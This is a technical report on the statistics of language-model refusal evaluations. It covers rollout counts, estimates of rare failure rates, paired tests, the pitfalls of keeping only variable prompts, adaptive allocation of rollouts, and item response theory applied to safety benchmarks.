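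Running more rollouts per prompt costs little compared with developing a model. Broadwater puts the cost of 50 rollouts on each of 225 prompts at $0.95 per model, including the judge, compared with $0.06 for three rollouts. Evaluators can also direct extra rollouts to the prompts most likely to produce failures. Broadwater and Broadwater used the text of each prompt and the results of the five-rollout run to rank the prompts on which Qwen had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that produced failures in the longer run, compared with 10% expected from a random choice.

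The all-k rate is useful for measuring over-refusal, because if a model refuses a harmless request in all ten tries, the user can't get help by asking again. Majority labels describe a model's usual behaviour but leave out its less common replies, so they are a poor guide to rare failures.

To estimate failures across millions of users, the developer needs the average failure rate, with each kind of request weighted by how often people send it. If users send a million harmful requests a day and the average failure rate is one in a million, the expected number of failures is one a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The expected number is the same without independence, but estimating it from a test requires prompts that resemble what users send. Gemma's 19.5% failure rate corresponds to 19,500 failures in 100,000 queries like Broadwater's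 90 prompts, not in 100,000 ordinary queries.

Directly confirming a failure rate of one in a million is rarely practical because, by the rule of three, it would take about three million different prompts without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the failure probability of each query in a small test set and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries and later ones come from the same source, which may not hold once a model is in public use.

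Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst failure probabilities among unseen queries. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the results for the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The result is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of request.

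## What is gained and lost by keeping only variable prompts?

Most prompts in a refusal set get the same label on every rollout. An evaluator testing whether a new system prompt or a model update affects refusals may therefore keep only the variable prompts, which the model refused on some rollouts and answered on others. Some researchers use a looser form of this selection when they build their sets. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) included borderline prompts to get a mix of refusals and answers, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) dropped prompts whose baseline rollouts lacked the material its experiments needed.

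The case for restriction is simple. If a model refuses a prompt on every rollout both before and after a change, the paired difference for that prompt is zero. The prompt uses up rollouts but gives no evidence about whether the change raised or lowered refusals. (Item response theory, a statistical theory of test design, gives a related reason to prefer items with uncertain outcomes.)

### Standard tests already leave invariant prompts out

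McNemar's test, which the earlier comparison of two model versions used, needs only two counts. If the old version alone refused b prompts and the new version alone refused c, the usual large-sample form of the test is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The formula doesn't use prompts that both versions refused or both answered. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with 161 cancer patients. After a further course of treatment, 16 patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The test uses only these 22 patients, so z is 10/√22, or 2.13, and the p-value is 0.033. A more complicated test that uses all 161 gives a p-value of 0.034.

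The choice between versions of the test matters more. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.053 for the same patients, but Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is too cautious. Over 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, its false-positive rate averaged 2.0% when the nominal rate was 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. For the earlier example of 15 prompts against 5, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.041 and the mid-p version gives 0.027.

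Conditional logistic regression extends this approach to several rollouts per prompt. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx,

where x is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, α is a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, and β is the change in the log odds of refusal. To avoid estimating hundreds of values of α, the method takes the total number of refusals for each prompt as given and asks how they divide between the versions. With one rollout per version and one refusal in total, the chance that the refusal came from the new version is e^β / (1 + e^β), and α has cancelled out. With two refusals or none, only one division is possible. Its probability is 1 whatever the value of β, so the prompt has no influence on the estimate. With more rollouts, the same is true of any prompt whose labels all agree across both versions.

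In the example, the estimate of e^β is 5/15, so the update cut the odds of refusal to a third of what they were. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate constant for each prompt would give a ninth, the square of the right answer, because there is too little data to estimate each constant.

But the same odds ratio can correspond to different changes in the refusal rate. Cutting the odds to a third lowers a refusal probability of 50% by 25 points, to 25%, but lowers one of 99% by only about 2 points, to 97.1%. Conditional logistic regression doesn't estimate α, so its odds ratio can't be converted into a change in percentage points. To report that change, an evaluator has to return to the individual prompts and decide which ones to average over.

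Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, shows how much dropping groups whose outcome never varies can change an estimate. In a study of whether democracies are more likely to have leaders with graduate degrees, a linear regression on all 1,146 observations puts the effect at 26.0 percentage points. Leaving out the 190 observations from countries where no leader ever had such a degree raises it to 29.5, because the full regression counts the effect in those observations as exactly zero and includes those zeros in the average. The ratio of the effect to its standard error hardly changes, rising from 6.0 to 6.4.

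Beck recommends reporting both figures, since no data can establish whether the effect in the dropped countries is zero. Evaluators can collect more data by drawing another hundred rollouts of a prompt, which puts them in a better position than political scientists, who cannot rerun a country's history.

### The same evidence and a larger headline

Suppose an evaluator tests a change on 500 prompts, of which 100 are variable. On those 100, the change lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points between prompts. It has no effect on the other 400.

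The standard error for the subset is 30/√100, or 3 points. The mean effect on the full set is 2 points. The average squared difference is 30² + 10² = 1,000 on the variable prompts and zero on the rest, so it is 200 overall. Subtracting 2² leaves a variance of 196 and a standard deviation of 14 points, so the standard error for the full set is 14/√500, or 0.63 points.

| | 100 variable prompts | All 500 prompts |
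|---|---|---|
| Mean fall in refusal rate | 10 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation between prompts | 30 points | 14 points |
| Standard error | 3.0 points | 0.63 points |
| z (effect divided by standard error) | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 8.4 points | 1.8 points |

Dropping 400 of the 500 prompts after the fact made the headline effect five times larger but added almost no evidence. The small gain in z comes from a change of estimand. The standard error for the full set allows for the chance that another draw of 500 prompts would contain more or fewer variable ones, while the standard error for the remaining 100 does not. If only these 500 prompts matter, dropping the 400 multiplies both the effect and its standard error by five, so z stays the same.

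In general, z on the full set equals z on the subset divided by √(1 + (1 − s)(m/d)²), where s is the share of prompts kept, m is the mean effect on them and d is the standard deviation. In the example the divisor is 1.04. It would reach 1.34 if the mean effect were as large as the standard deviation, but z would then be 10 on the subset and 7.5 on the full set, so the effect would be easy to detect with either.

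Filtering can also remove some of the judge's random errors. If the judge mislabels one rollout in a hundred and each prompt has ten rollouts per condition, errors on the 400 unaffected prompts lower z on the full set from 3.2 to about 3.1.

### The saving is in rollouts

The stronger argument for restriction is that it saves rollouts, but this holds only if the evaluator selects the prompts before running most of them. Shanks (2016) draws a similar distinction for psychology in *Regressive research*. Researchers can save money by giving a cheap questionnaire to many people and an expensive test only to those with extreme scores. Once everyone has taken both, discarding the people with middling scores loses statistical power for little benefit.

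With the same 500 prompts and ten rollouts per prompt in each condition, a full comparison uses 10,000 rollouts. An evaluator who first screens the prompts under the baseline uses 5,000 rollouts, then 2,000 fresh ones to compare the two conditions on the 100 variable prompts. The total is 7,000, or 30% fewer. The reduction is larger when the team reuses the screening. Testing ten changes against one baseline takes 55,000 rollouts with the full set and 16,000 with the screened set, including the screening.

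The team's gain depends on how it uses the other 39,000 rollouts. Suppose the average sampling variance on the variable prompts is 0.15. If the team uses the saved rollouts on the same 100 prompts, each prompt gets about 45 rollouts per condition. This raises z for each change from 3.3 to 3.9 for a claim about similar prompts, and from 5.8 to 12 for a claim about these prompts alone.

If more prompts of the same kind are freely available, the original 55,000 rollouts would be enough to screen about 1,700 prompts and run all ten comparisons on the 344 variable ones. This raises z to 6.2 for a claim about similar prompts, compared with about 5.2 from running 5,000 unscreened prompts once per condition. Screening therefore helps only modestly here, and its main benefit is that the team has 3,300 fewer prompts to write.

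These figures rest on two assumptions that may be wrong: that the screening finds the right prompts, and that the change has no effect on the other prompts.

### "Variable" depends on the number of rollouts

A prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being refused in all of ten rollouts, in which case the evaluator will discard it as invariant. The chance falls to 36% with 20 rollouts and to 0.6% with 100.

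In the running example from the section on rollouts, the average refusal rate is 90% and most prompts have a refusal probability near 0 or 1. The expected share of variable prompts is 7% with five rollouts, 10% with ten, 12% with twenty and 17% with a hundred. Two teams testing the same model on the same list with different numbers of rollouts would therefore keep different subsets and report different effects. The refusal rate on the kept prompts also no longer reflects the rate on the full list, since the prompts that vary in ten rollouts have an average refusal probability of only 56%.

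Judge errors also distort the selection. In the 500-prompt example, suppose the model always refuses the other 400 prompts and the judge misreads one refusal in a hundred as an answer. Over ten rollouts in each condition, about 73 of the 400 would appear to vary and would be kept along with the 100 that really do. The average effect on the "variable" prompts would drop from 10 points to 5.8 without any change in the model.

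The filter can also change which topics the test covers. An evaluator who kept only the unstable prompts from Larsen's set would have a much larger share of copyright requests and no self-harm requests at all. The evaluator could then learn little about how the model handles self-harm from a change in the refusal rate on that set.

### Reusing the selection data creates false effects

Suppose the evaluator runs a prompt with a refusal probability of 95% ten times and keeps it only if at least one rollout was an answer. Among the prompts of this kind that pass, the average refusal rate in those ten rollouts is

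(0.95 − 0.95¹⁰) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 87.5%.

Suppose each prompt has a true refusal rate of 95%, and the evaluator keeps only prompts that produce both refusals and non-refusals in ten rollouts. The kept prompts will average about 87.5% refusals in those rollouts, but about 95% on a rerun. If the evaluator uses the first ten rollouts as the baseline and the rerun to test a new system prompt, refusals will seem to rise by 7.5 points even if the system prompt does nothing. With 500 such prompts, about 200 would pass the filter, and the false effect would have a z-score of about 12.

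This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme when there is no comparison group. For harmful requests, the error tends to make a useless safety measure look effective, because most of the prompts have a refusal probability close to 1, and those that pass the filter tend to be refused more often when retested. For harmless requests, it tends to make a useless change look as if it reduced over-refusal. Prompts with a 5% refusal probability that pass the filter average a 12.5% refusal rate at first, then fall back towards 5% when retested.

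A mixed set has a smaller bias because many of its variable prompts have refusal rates well inside the range from 0% to 100%. In the running example, the prompts that vary over two rollouts have a measured rate of 50% by definition, and a rerun would give 54.4% on average. With ten rollouts, the rate would move only from 55.1% to 55.9%. The bias is worst when prompts are selected using few rollouts or when most of them are close to one end of the range.

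Brain-imaging researchers have had a similar problem. A scan measures activity in tens of thousands of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, and researchers often select the ones that respond to a task for further analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it double dipping when the selection and the analysis use the same data. They selected voxels using all the data from one experiment, then used the activity in those voxels to predict which of two tasks a person was doing. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but the method did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels using separate data, accuracy on the real data fell to chance. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis with double dipping, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues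 do not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

Using data twice can be valid. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the general claim that it invalidates statistical inference, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues themselves accept selection if, when there is no real effect, the criterion is independent of the result. McNemar's test and conditional logistic regression meet this condition because they drop a prompt only if all its labels across both conditions agree, a rule that treats the conditions alike.

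If the evaluator keeps the 95% prompt only when its twenty labels are not all the same, with ten rollouts in each condition and no real effect, its measured rate when kept averages 92.2%. That is too low, but by the same amount in both conditions, so the difference is still zero on average. Every prompt dropped under this rule has a measured difference of exactly zero, so multiplying the measured effect on the subset by the share of prompts kept gives the measured effect on the full set. For example, a 10-point effect on the 20% of prompts kept is a 2-point effect on the full set.

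### Selecting on one condition or one model

Fresh rollouts remove the false effect of reusing data, but they don't measure changes on prompts that the filter has already discarded. Suppose that the change in the 500-prompt example also lowers the refusal probability of 40 of the other 400 prompts from 100% to 50%. The true fall over the full set is then 6 points. An evaluator who selected on the baseline alone will still measure a fall of 10 points on the 100 variable prompts, multiply it by their 20% share and report 2 points for the full set. The missing 4 points come from requests that the model used to refuse every time and now answers half the time, which are probably the ones the developer most needs to know about.

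A similar bias affects comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each refuse 90% of the prompts in the running example on average, and the evaluator keeps the prompts on which A varied in ten rollouts. A's average refusal probability on these is 56%. B's will be closer to 90%, because the evaluator chose the prompts using A's responses, not B's. Shanks gives the general rule that if two measures have a correlation of r, a case z standard deviations from the average on one is expected to be rz standard deviations from the average on the other. If the models' refusal probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, B's expected rate on the selected prompts is 73%, 17 points above A's, even though the models refuse equally often on the full set. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap is about 3 points.

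More rollouts will not close that gap, because it is a real difference on a set of prompts that favours one model. The same gap can also appear between two versions of one model. If an update makes responses to some prompts more variable and responses to others less variable without changing the average, a subset chosen on the old version will contain mostly prompts that became less variable.

### How to select safely

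*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends either fixing the selection criteria before seeing the data or using different trials for selection and testing. An evaluator should do both. The criteria have to specify the number of screening rollouts, the range of refusal rates to keep, the model, the settings and the judge, because each affects which prompts pass. After screening, the evaluator should draw new rollouts for both conditions, including the baseline.

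*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain treatment trials, suggests taking several measurements before treatment begins and giving each patient both the treatment and the control in separate periods. Giving patients both is often impractical in medicine because the first treatment may still be having an effect when the next period starts. It is easy with language models because one rollout doesn't affect another.

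To compare two models, the evaluator can keep prompts whose labels vary when both models' labels are combined, or select prompts using a third model that resembles each of them about equally. It is hard to verify that the third model meets this condition.

The report should give the effect on the subset and on the full set, and the share of prompts kept. If prompts were selected using only the baseline, the evaluator also has to test a random sample of the excluded prompts, because multiplying the subset effect by the share kept misses any change in them. In the example with 40 newly unstable prompts, a random sample of 50 of the 400 excluded prompts would contain about five of them. If the average change is 10 points on the variable prompts and 5 points on the sample of excluded ones, the estimate for the full set is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points. If none of the 50 changes, the rule of three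 gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of excluded prompts that changed.

### Keeping every prompt but varying the rollouts

An evaluator can get much of the saving without dropping any prompts by giving more rollouts to the ones that vary most. If prompt i has refusal probability pᵢ and gets kᵢ rollouts, the variance of the refusal rate on a fixed list of n prompts is

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / kᵢ.

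For a given total number of rollouts, the standard error is smallest when kᵢ, the number given to prompt i, is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). This is called Neyman allocation and comes from survey sampling. In the five-prompt set from the first section, prompts A, B and E never vary, so all the rollouts should go to C (p = 0.9) and D (p = 0.5), in the ratio 0.3 to 0.5. With 50 rollouts, C gets about 19 and D about 31, and the standard error is 2.3 points. Giving each of the five prompts 10 rollouts would make it 3.7 points.

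In the running example, the best allocation of rollouts would cut the variance to 16% of its value under equal allocation. This reduction applies only to a fixed list of prompts, because no allocation of rollouts can reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

Nobody knows p in advance, so *Position* describes running every question a few times, estimating each one's standard deviation, and dividing the remaining budget in proportion. But a prompt with ten refusals in ten runs has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no more rollouts, just as it would under the hard filter, even though its p could easily be 0.95.

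*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which divides human checks among groups of model outputs, avoids variance estimates of zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each group's first results. With this method, a prompt with ten refusals in ten would have an estimated refusal rate of 95.5% and get 42% as many new rollouts as one with five in ten. That is probably too many for a refusal set. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a hierarchical model, which estimates from the whole set how often a prompt with unanimous labels turns out to vary. With the distribution of p in the running example, such a model would give the prompt with ten refusals about a tenth as many new rollouts as the one with five.

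Shen and colleagues tested their method on 1,418 questions in mathematics, science and programming, using 1,024 recorded answers to each from six models. The table shows the variance of the average score as a percentage of its variance under equal allocation.

| Average rollouts per question | If p were known | First results at face value | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.7% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
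| 16 | 39.9% | 92.6% | 80.1% |
| 32 | 39.5% | 91.9% | 73.0% |
| 64 | 39.3% | 91.5% | 66.4% |

Taking the first results at face value captured little of the possible gain, even though Shen and colleagues tuned that method with hindsight. The hierarchical model did better, and equal allocation would need about 107 rollouts per question to match its results with 64. With an average of eight rollouts per question, waiting for the first results cancelled out the benefit. The possible gain is larger in theory for refusal sets, because more of their prompts hardly vary, but finding the few that vary may also take more rollouts. Nobody seems to have tested the method on refusals.

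When prompts get different numbers of rollouts, the evaluator has to average the prompts' refusal rates rather than pool all the labels. Suppose a model always refuses 80 prompts, which get 5 rollouts each, and refuses another 20 half the time, which get 30 rollouts each. The true refusal rate is 90%, but 70% of the pooled labels are refusals.

Combining the first results with the later ones can also cause bias. Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt twice, stops if both replies are refusals, and otherwise runs it eight more times. If the refusal probability is 90%, the evaluator stops after two runs 81% of the time and records 100%. The recorded rate averages 96.5%. Any rule that stops early on prompts whose labels agree has this problem. Shen and colleagues avoid it by giving every question at least one new rollout in the second stage, averaging each stage separately, and combining the two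 averages with weights they chose before the test. Each average is unbiased, so the combination is too.

Neyman allocation is the wrong choice when an evaluator is looking for rare failures, because it gives the fewest rollouts to prompts that a model almost always refuses. The evaluator needs thousands of rollouts on those prompts to find out whether the model ever answers.

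## What does item response theory say about which prompts to keep?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists use to design exams. These models explain each answer by a trait of the test-taker, such as mathematical ability, and by properties of the question. In a refusal test, the test-takers are language models and the questions, or items, are prompts. Exam designers use IRT to find the items that reveal most about the trait, which tend to be those with uncertain outcomes. Most IRT studies look at variation between models rather than between rollouts of one model, so their results may not justify keeping only variable prompts.

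### The two-parameter model

Most IRT studies of safety benchmarks use the two-parameter logistic model (2PL). For harmful requests, it gives the probability that a language model refuses a prompt as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the language model's trait, its general tendency to refuse. Researchers usually scale it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model refuses it half the time. The prompt's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises around that point.

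Suppose a prompt's difficulty, b, is 0 and its discrimination, a, is 2. A model one standard deviation below average then refuses the prompt 12% of the time, an average model 50%, and a model one standard deviation above average 88%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the prompt distinguishes the models much less. The simpler Rasch model gives every prompt the same discrimination.

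*Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that, for a fixed model, the IRT probability P is that model's chance of success on the prompt. In a refusal test, P is therefore the refusal probability p. IRT also assumes that one number for the model and two for the prompt are enough to determine P.

### Noise for a rate, information for a trait

When an evaluator wants the refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts, the sampling variance of each label only adds error to the estimate. This variance is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model refuses the prompt, and it is largest when P is 0.5.

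An evaluator who wants to know θ also needs P to change when θ changes. The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P), which is also largest at 0.5. The information in one label is the square of this slope divided by the label's variance:

I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P).

Squaring the slope gives two factors of P(1 − P), and dividing by the variance removes one of them. For a prompt with a = 2, the numbers are:

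| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one label | 50 points | 22 points |
| Rise in P when θ rises by 0.1 | 5 points | 1 point |
| Information about θ | 1.0 | 0.19 |

The label is more than twice as noisy at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.95, but P changes about five times as much for the same small change in θ. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An evaluator could reach a standard error of 0.2 with 25 prompts at P = 0.5, but would need about 132 at P = 0.95.

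High discrimination helps only near the prompt's difficulty. A prompt with a = 8 gives 16 units of information about a model whose θ equals b, but only 0.02 about a model one standard deviation away. A prompt with a = 2 gives 0.42 at that distance. A test for models of widely varying strictness therefore needs prompts with a range of difficulties.

The formula does not show how to estimate a refusal rate. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that are most informative about a model, the model will refuse about half of them, however often it refuses prompts in the full set. The evaluator has to use θ to predict the rate on the full set.

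The 2PL also describes how a change to one model might affect different prompts. Under the 2PL, log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b), so a new system prompt that lowers θ by 0.5 lowers the log odds of refusing each prompt by 0.5a. If all prompts have the same a, this is the conditional logistic regression from the previous section, in which refusal probabilities near 50% change much more than those near 0% or 100%. The argument for variable prompts is therefore strongest when a change affects all prompts through θ. It fails if an update makes the model answer one kind of request that it used to refuse every time.

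### Variation across models and across rollouts

A prompt can have the same outcome for every model without having the same outcome on every rollout of one model, and vice versa. The table gives the refusal probabilities of three imaginary models on four prompts.

| Prompt | Strict model | Middle model | Lenient model | Varies across rollouts? | Varies across models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 100% | 100% | No | No |
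| G | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| H | 100% | 100% | 0% | No | Yes |
| J | 90% | 50% | 10% | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator who keeps only the prompts on which one model's responses vary across rollouts will keep G and J. This drops H, even though a single rollout on H is enough to identify the lenient model, and keeps G, which cannot be used to separate the models.

IRT studies usually drop prompts that have the same outcome for every model. If each model's refusal probability were known accurately, this rule would remove F and G. With one sampled reply per model, G will usually stay in, because three models that each refuse it half the time give mixed labels in 75% of runs. With a hundred models, G will almost always stay in, although its fitted value of a should be close to zero.

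If each model gives one greedy reply, the fitted P is roughly the share of models with a given θ that refuse the prompt. P(1 − P) therefore measures disagreement between models with the same θ, and it can be large even if each model would repeat its own answer on every rollout.

Low discrimination across models also doesn't prove a prompt is useless for testing a change to one model. A new system prompt could lower the refusal rate on G from 50% to 20% in all three models. IRT studies that compare many models are therefore weak support for keeping only the prompts that vary across one model's rollouts.

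### Short tests and random samples

Computerized adaptive testing uses the information formula to choose prompts one at a time. The evaluator starts by assuming an average θ and sends the prompt with the most information at that value. After each reply, the evaluator updates the estimate of θ and uses it to choose the next prompt. After a refusal, the next prompt tends to be one that fewer models refuse. The evaluator needs a and b for every prompt beforehand, and gets them by fitting them to the replies of other models.

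Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts, covering harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness. They collected one reply per prompt at temperature zero from up to 192 models, then removed prompts that had no valid replies or the same outcome for every model. This removed only 188 prompts (3.6%). By contrast, in the running example from earlier sections, about 90% of prompts would have the same outcome in all ten rollouts of one model.

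The researchers fitted the prompt parameters on three quarters of the models, then predicted the full benchmark scores of the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen prompts gave an error 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones. With 25 prompts, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

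Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that using ten adaptive prompts saves 97% to 99% of the cost of a full benchmark. Ten random prompts save just as much, so the benefit of IRT is lower error. If the error of a random sample falls with the square root of its size, ten adaptive prompts give about the same error as 15 to 23 random ones.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran a similar test on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They measured how well a short test reproduced the ranking of ten held-out models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. These are some of their results:

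| Benchmark | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On AIR-Bench, random selection matched adaptive selection at about 50 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few prompts with high discrimination. Adaptive testing uses them up quickly, and a larger random sample is likely to include some of them. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

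Random selection probably also catches up because it estimates the full score directly. An adaptive test has to convert θ into a score, and two models with the same θ can have different scores. More adaptive prompts make the estimate of θ more precise but do not remove that difference.

The two studies have different results for HarmBench, where only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a benefit from adaptive testing. They predicted scores rather than rankings and used more models and a different judge, so it's hard to tell which of these differences explains the result. Both studies suggest that careful selection helps most when the budget is a few dozen prompts or fewer.

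Tests that short are too imprecise for many purposes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-prompt test of refusal strictness. Its typical error was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for random prompts. That is precise enough to place a model roughly among 192 others, but not to detect a change of 2 or 3 points in its refusal rate after an update. Adaptive tests can also give the old and new versions different prompts, which loses the benefit of pairing.

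IRT can also give widely spaced estimates to models with similar plain scores, but much of this spread comes from the change of scale. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had a safety score above 0.95, and Spagliardi and colleagues estimated their θ values at anywhere from 1.19 to 6.06. Plain scores in this range can already reflect a large difference, since scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on 1,000 prompts mean 43 unsafe replies and 1. The θ estimates put the models in almost the same order as the plain scores on every benchmark (rank correlations of at least 0.97). At the top of the scale, a model's exact position depends on one or two labels.

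### How reliable are the item parameters?

Choosing prompts by their discrimination, a, works only if the estimates of a are accurate. Exams often have thousands of test-takers, but safety benchmarks have many prompts and few models. If every model above some θ happens to refuse a prompt and every model below it answers, the best-fitting value of a is infinite.

To check the estimates, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. On average, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. This is the regression to the mean described in the previous section, and it occurs because the prompts were chosen for their extreme estimates.

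Adding priors that pull extreme values of a towards more typical ones raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Without such priors, a "most informative" subset chosen from one group of models would partly consist of prompts whose estimated values of a were high by chance.

How much discrimination really varies is also uncertain. Standard significance tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored it on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the criterion's result to the size of its penalty and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Some of that spread must be estimation error, given how much the unregularized values changed between halves.

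### One trait or several

The 2PL model assumes that a single trait explains all the replies. If that assumption is wrong, a prompt can have low discrimination because it measures something else, and an evaluator who drops it will remove that subject from the test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each benchmark and compared them across 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones. The researchers call this shared factor "refusal strictness".

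A prompt that is highly informative about strictness separates cautious models from permissive ones, but it does not necessarily separate models that can recognize harm from models that cannot. A model that refuses everything will get the top score on a short test made only of such prompts. The test therefore also needs harmless prompts, scored separately.

The direction of scoring also matters. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptive prompts reproduced the ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counted as 1 on all three, raised the correlation to 0.96. However, the reversed average measures strictness, so a high value can no longer be read as a good safety result.

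AdvBench was in a different factor, along with a benchmark of health questions. Only these two benchmarks scored replies by string matching, so they may be grouped together partly because of the scoring method rather than anything about harm.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single trait within one benchmark. They used results for 81 language models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. The leaderboard's HarmBench data did not fit one trait well. The researchers hid a fifth of the labels, fitted several IRT models to the rest and scored their predictions with log-loss, where lower is better. The best single-trait IRT model scored 0.322. An IRT model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material scored 0.258.

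The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. Copyright was also the least stable category in Larsen's study, so a filter based on rollouts would favour a topic that measures a partly different trait. With copyright removed, two traits still predicted the remaining labels slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better).

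However, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found one dominant dimension in refusals of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. That dimension was 7.4 times as large as the next, perhaps partly because MultiJail has no copyright category. On a second set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' threshold of 3. A single trait seems to be a fair approximation for some sets of direct harmful requests, but a poor one for mixed benchmarks.

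### Uninformative and wrongly keyed prompts

Stewart and colleagues set out to study four HELM Safety datasets of harmful requests, but three were too easy for the models. The average pass rates on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest were between 92% and 94%. These datasets could still separate weaker models. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, and only 2 of its 400 prompts had the same outcome for every model.

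A strict scoring rule contributed to that variation. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the highest safety score. A looser rule would have raised the pass rate and probably left more prompts on which all the models agreed, so whether a prompt is "informative" depends partly on how replies are scored.

They also looked for prompts on which models from different developers behaved differently despite having similar values of θ. They flagged 13 HarmBench prompts when comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models, but only one flag remained when they matched the models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests. The single overall trait may have masked differences between types of request, although the narrower matching could also have absorbed real differences between developers. Flagged prompts are therefore worth reading, but a flag alone doesn't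 justify deleting one.

IRT can also help find prompts with the wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model, which implies that success on one item should never correlate negatively with success on another. An item that better models tend to get wrong more often than weaker ones is therefore suspect.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more elaborate test. For each item, they fitted one curve in which very strong models always agree with the answer key and another in which they never do. If the second fitted better, they flagged the item. They applied the test to 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled according to a reference check in which GPT-5.4 combined the judgments of several strong models.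 Most of the benchmarks tested factual knowledge or preferences between replies, not refusals.

Before the analysis, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer. The models got most of these items right, and many of those were clear-cut safety cases. On some items, however, every model's answer differed from the key. Land and Bikel examined these separately because unanimous disagreement with the key suggests a labelling error. An evaluator who deletes invariant prompts without reading them can lose the clearest evidence of such errors.

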